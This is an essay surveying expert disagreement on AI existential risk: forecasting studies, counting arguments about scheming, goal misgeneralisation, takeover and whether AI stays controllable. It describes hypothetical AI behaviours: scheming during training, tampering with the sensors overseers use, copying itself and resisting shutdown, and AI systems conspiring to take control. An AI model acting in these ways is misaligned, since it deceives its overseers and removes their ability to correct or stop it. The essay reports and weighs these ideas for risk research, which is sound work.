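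The team accepted much of the core argument. Most members agreed that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that a system trained on a good objective may still end up with a different one. They disagreed most with Yudkowsky about remedies. He thinks somebody will have to use a powerful AI to perform a "pivotal act", a single large step that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. Most of the team thought people could end the danger more gradually, for instance through regulation and cooperation between labs.

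The table covers six of the claims that divided the team most. It counts only the members who explained their ratings, and "agree" and "disagree" include "mostly agree" and "mostly disagree".

| Claim (shortened) | Agree | Unclear | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building only weak or narrow AI won't be enough to end the danger | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
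| An AI able to end the danger would also be able to kill everyone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Many alignment problems won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody knows how to give a system particular inner properties, or check for them | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AI thinks in an utterly alien way | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two people who mostly disagreed about inner properties were counting on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Their colleagues knew that research equally well but were less sure it would succeed in time.

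Team members also often agreed with Yudkowsky's claims as stated but not with what he thought they implied. For example, he claims that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence. Four members who commented mostly agreed, but one added that the claim is a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure causes extinction. The team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for each claim and its implications.

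Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, takes a similar position. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but he thinks the arguments make this plausible enough to justify a lot of work to prevent it.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 left open whether its participants had failed to agree because they hadn't understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group who had much more time to talk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement.

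Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers chose people who would argue well, so neither group represents AI researchers or lab staff. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this may be the most important century. Half of the sceptics spent 80 hours or more on the project, while the median for the concerned group was 31 hours. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

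By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well. The concerned participants wrote that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics gave the same reasons themselves. The sceptics, in turn, correctly listed unsolved alignment, instrumental convergence and reckless competition among the concerned group's arguments. One sceptic, listing those arguments, complained about the "smug dismissiveness" of the sceptics' own team. This is close to passing an ideological Turing test, although nobody had to answer questions for an hour, and some participants still felt that the other group misunderstood them.

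Their estimates hardly moved.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
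| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics did little to cause even the small fall in the concerned group's median estimate. Six members of the group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4.

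The definition of "existential catastrophe" explains part of the gap between the groups. It covered extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over eight billion healthy people would not count, although most defenders of the argument would call it an existential catastrophe. But the groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill most people, so they weren't just disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

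Timing explains more of the disagreement. The sceptics and the concerned group both expected very powerful AI this century, and they gave fairly similar chances of something going very badly wrong within a thousand years. But the sceptics expected people to stay in charge for about four centuries longer than the concerned group did.

### Why the cruxes explained so little

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes that people could check by 2030. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 and made forecasts about 33. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasters expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

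Part of the reason is mathematical. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is a positive answer to the crux, a consistent forecaster's estimates have to satisfy

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*).

In one of the report's illustrations, a concerned person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to the crux is yes. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the answer is yes and rise to 29.7% if it's no. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is their starting estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). For the same reason, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever going above 1%.

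Two people can expect the answer to a crux to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is to come true. If they agree on that, neither expects their own estimate to move in any particular direction. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often made similar forecasts about AI's near future, so the answers to near-term questions couldn't be expected to narrow the gap much.

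The event could still change some people's minds despite the small average effect. The sceptics typically found theory unpersuasive but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 demonstrated part of what the METR question describes, and asking the same 22 people again would show whether that was enough to change their minds.

People in each group also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. They might be deferring to those peers, or reasonably guessing that people they trust would have found new evidence.

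### Will advanced AI have goals of its own?

Katja Grace, who started the AI Impacts surveys, thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she has found gaps in the argument for it. One of her main objections is that "goal-directed" can mean several things, and only some of them are dangerous.

The dangerous kind of AI is close to a utility maximiser, a system that scores every possible outcome and always takes the action it expects to score highest. It has a reason to control anything that might help raise its score. But no physical machine can do all the necessary computation, so real systems fall on a spectrum from a thermostat to a machine that buys up research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as which way to move in the hallway. It could tidy reliably without ever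 looking for a strange new way to get a tidy house.

Companies want AI that can pursue goals because it saves them from planning every step. But if single-minded systems keep causing nasty surprises, customers have a reason to buy less single-minded ones. Grace points out that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

She also questions whether a system with inconsistent preferences would become more single-minded by trying to correct them. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still inconsistent, because it now ranks bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

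In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that the danger from an AI depends more on how difficult its task is than on how the AI works internally. They agree that an AI could drive a car without being dangerous. But nobody has managed to prevent all diseases, so an AI that could do it reliably would have to find methods that people haven't found. Many of those methods would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people, whether or not the AI was a utility maximiser. Competition also makes tasks harder. A party that uses AI to win an election will soon need a better AI, because its opponents will have AI too.

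This is a good reply to the household robot example, but its strength depends on how hard a task must be before the obvious ways of doing it become catastrophic. Jenner and Treutlein admit that their view on this comes from "fuzzy intuitions".

### The counting argument

Even if AI systems have goals, those goals could be good. One reason to doubt that they will be is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains the general form, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys among the possibilities, you should expect an X unless you have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the premise is that far more possible goals would be bad for people than would be compatible with their survival.

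The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a version of this argument in a 2023 report on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals would give it a reason to behave well during training, while the goals open to a system that isn't scheming are far fewer. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers train advanced, goal-directed AI with ordinary methods.

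Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Suppose a network trained on photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" has to label ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them, and only one is completely right. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Real networks do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

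Some of their critics conceded that just counting goals is a weak argument. Others objected to comparing scheming with memorisation. One wrote that networks often used to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, and that researchers had to find ways to avoid this. Nobody has yet found equivalent methods for scheming, and developers may not get many attempts. It is a technical question how much of the improvement came from deliberate fixes and how much from the way networks learn anyway, and neither side can settle it by counting.

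An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues partly supports each side. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, so it had learned the wrong goal even though it had performed well in training. But moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which was an easy fix because the researchers knew which mistake to look for.

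If Belrose and Pope are right, one important reason to expect deceptive AI disappears. Their title claims more than that, because an AI might scheme for other reasons, and AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways that don't involve scheming.

### Can people correct the failures?

Grace also questions whether an AI's values have to be exactly right. People's values differ, and most of us would not consider it a catastrophe if someone with slightly different values were in charge. Yudkowsky once argued that leaving out just one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, might produce a future in which one pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to forgetting the nose when drawing a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but AI image generators almost never do, because they have learned from so many photographs.

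Mathematically, small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let *U* be the true value of an outcome and *U*′ the AI's estimate of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If *s*\* is the best outcome and *s*′ is the one the AI prefers, then

*U*(*s*′) ≥ *U*′(*s*′) − ε ≥ *U*′(*s*\*) − ε ≥ *U*(*s*\*) − 2ε.

If an AI's estimate of each option's value is off by at most ε, the option it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Jenner and Treutlein accept this, but they expect errors that are tiny in ordinary situations and enormous in a few unusual ones. Suppose an AI can tamper with the sensors that people use to check its work. If its training rewarded whatever looked good to people, it may rate a disaster with perfect sensor readings as highly as a real success. A capable system that searches for the highest score is likely to find even a single error of this kind.

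They make a similar point about faces. An image generator imitates the kind of picture it has already seen, but searching for the image that a face-recognition program rates as most face-like doesn't produce a face. They argue that an AI that does things no person has done is more like this search than like the image generator.

Jenner and Treutlein regard whether people would notice such errors in time as one of the main cruxes. They think trial and error will probably stop working before AI is good enough to take over alignment research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much more confident in trial and error. Their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Prospect contrasts the paper with the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to have unknowable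 and dangerous motives.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This answers only the popular version of the paperclip argument, but they also consider a harder version, in which an AI behaves well in tests and becomes harmful once it has power. They call deception an engineering problem that developers already test for, and they evidently reject the harder version because they trust testing and monitoring.

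Kokotajlo and his colleagues have replied at length, denying that people could control a very capable AI without also aligning it. The Hugging Face breach fits neither view neatly, since one company's safeguards failed and another's worked.

### How much power does intelligence bring?

People may not need to correct every failure if an AI with bad goals is too weak to do much harm. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge and institutions that other people built. An AI slightly smarter than a person would also depend on society, which might refuse it property, votes or trust.

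She adds that the whole argument also seems to imply that corporations will end humanity, since they pursue goals that differ from ours and can do things no individual can. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect that outcome.

Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation consists of a limited number of people who coordinate imperfectly, so it has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. They argue that AI has no such limit, and that developers will keep making it more capable until some system could take over. A reader objected that the rest of the world would also become more powerful in the meantime. A modern soldier is far more powerful than the 168 Spaniards who began the conquest of the Inca Empire, but no single soldier can take over a city today, because everyone else has better weapons too. On this view, the danger depends on whether AI systems would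 conspire with each other.

One of the two authors thought AI systems might eventually conspire, but said that humanity could lose control without a conspiracy. AI systems could obey the law and leave people as the legal owners of the economy, while people found it harder and harder to get what they wanted. The reader replied that people already live with corporations and governments that outsmart them, and are better off than in the Stone Age. The discussion had moved from a robot that protects its off switch to whether a gradual handover of power would be a catastrophe.

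### How fast can AI research be automated?

The time available for corrections depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Grace notes that feedback loops can be slow. Technology has helped people invent better technology for centuries without producing explosive progress within minutes. The Manhattan Project employed about 100,000 people and still took several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. This is a good argument against expecting sudden progress from a single, isolated AI, however brilliant, but it is weaker against a company that can run a great many copies of its best model. Grace agrees that the total amount of AI labour matters.

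A simple calculation shows why informed people can differ so much about speed. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research work almost instantly and the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*).

Progress doubles if AI does half the work, and becomes ten times faster if it does 90% and a hundred times faster if it does 99%. Two researchers could therefore agree that AI will do nearly all the work and still disagree tenfold about the speed of progress, because they expect different amounts of waiting for experiments, computing power or human decisions.

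In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected even very capable AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. That argument is strong for hospitals and courts but less reassuring for AI research, because a lab that wants to automate its own work doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan have since addressed this more directly in a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones, and they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

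AI has recently succeeded in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In AI research, some results are easy to check and others are not. A lab can quickly measure whether a new training method reduces errors, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. If choosing good ideas is the harder part to automate, as many of Field's interviewees expected, progress should slow as labs run out of improvements that are easy to measure. If AI learns to choose ideas as well, the sceptics lose one of their best reasons for expecting gradual change.

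### Who has to prove what?

Some of these disputes continue because the two sides want different kinds of evidence. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described this in "More is Different for AI", the series that machine-learning researchers rated highest in Gates and Burns's study. He distinguishes two approaches to AI safety. Researchers using the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which of them will get worse. Those using the philosophy approach reason about very advanced systems, with thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser. People committed to the engineering approach tend to find the philosophy confused and ungrounded, while those committed to the philosophy approach tend to think that most engineering work misses the long-term problem.

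Steinhardt works mainly as an engineer but thinks machine-learning researchers undervalue philosophical arguments. Larger AI systems have repeatedly developed abilities that smaller ones lacked, so a researcher who looks only at current systems will miss some problems that arise in later ones. He also thinks experimental findings often apply to future systems better than philosophers expect.

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's project divided in much the same way. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants were more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future. The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. Learning more about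 AI won't settle which of these is the better comparison.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* takes the engineering side against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that they neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could disprove. It is fair to demand both from anyone who says disaster is nearly certain, but less fair to ignore the risk because they are missing. The claim that AI will remain controllable as it surpasses people is also a forecast about systems nobody has tested.

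Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in 2023 that AI researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, a cautious accountant for a toll bridge assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, mostly in heavy trucks. Bensinger thinks AI researchers behave like the accountant, predicting modest effects because these sound sober, when they should prepare for much larger ones, as the engineer does.

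He thinks researchers also fail to act because they wait for an unmistakable alarm that may never come, assume that AGI will resemble familiar systems, and think of human extinction as something from myths and films rather than as the death of everyone they know.

All of this may be true of some researchers, but it attributes their inaction to their psychology rather than to their reasons. One reader's more charitable explanation is that many of them don't think abstract arguments provide much evidence. If so, the gap between the probabilities researchers report to AI Impacts and how they behave at work is less puzzling than Bensinger suggests.

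The bridge example also leaves out cost. Engineers design for heavy trucks because the extra steel is affordable, but they don't design for everything imaginable. How much evidence people should demand before taking a precaution depends on what they would have to give up for it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project said a 1% risk was high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying the same way as to a 25% chance.

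Any precaution justified at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is also justified at the concerned group's 20%. Testing new models for the ability to copy themselves may well be a small enough burden for both groups to support. Stopping AI development for years would be a far greater burden, and the difference between their estimates could determine whether each group supports it.
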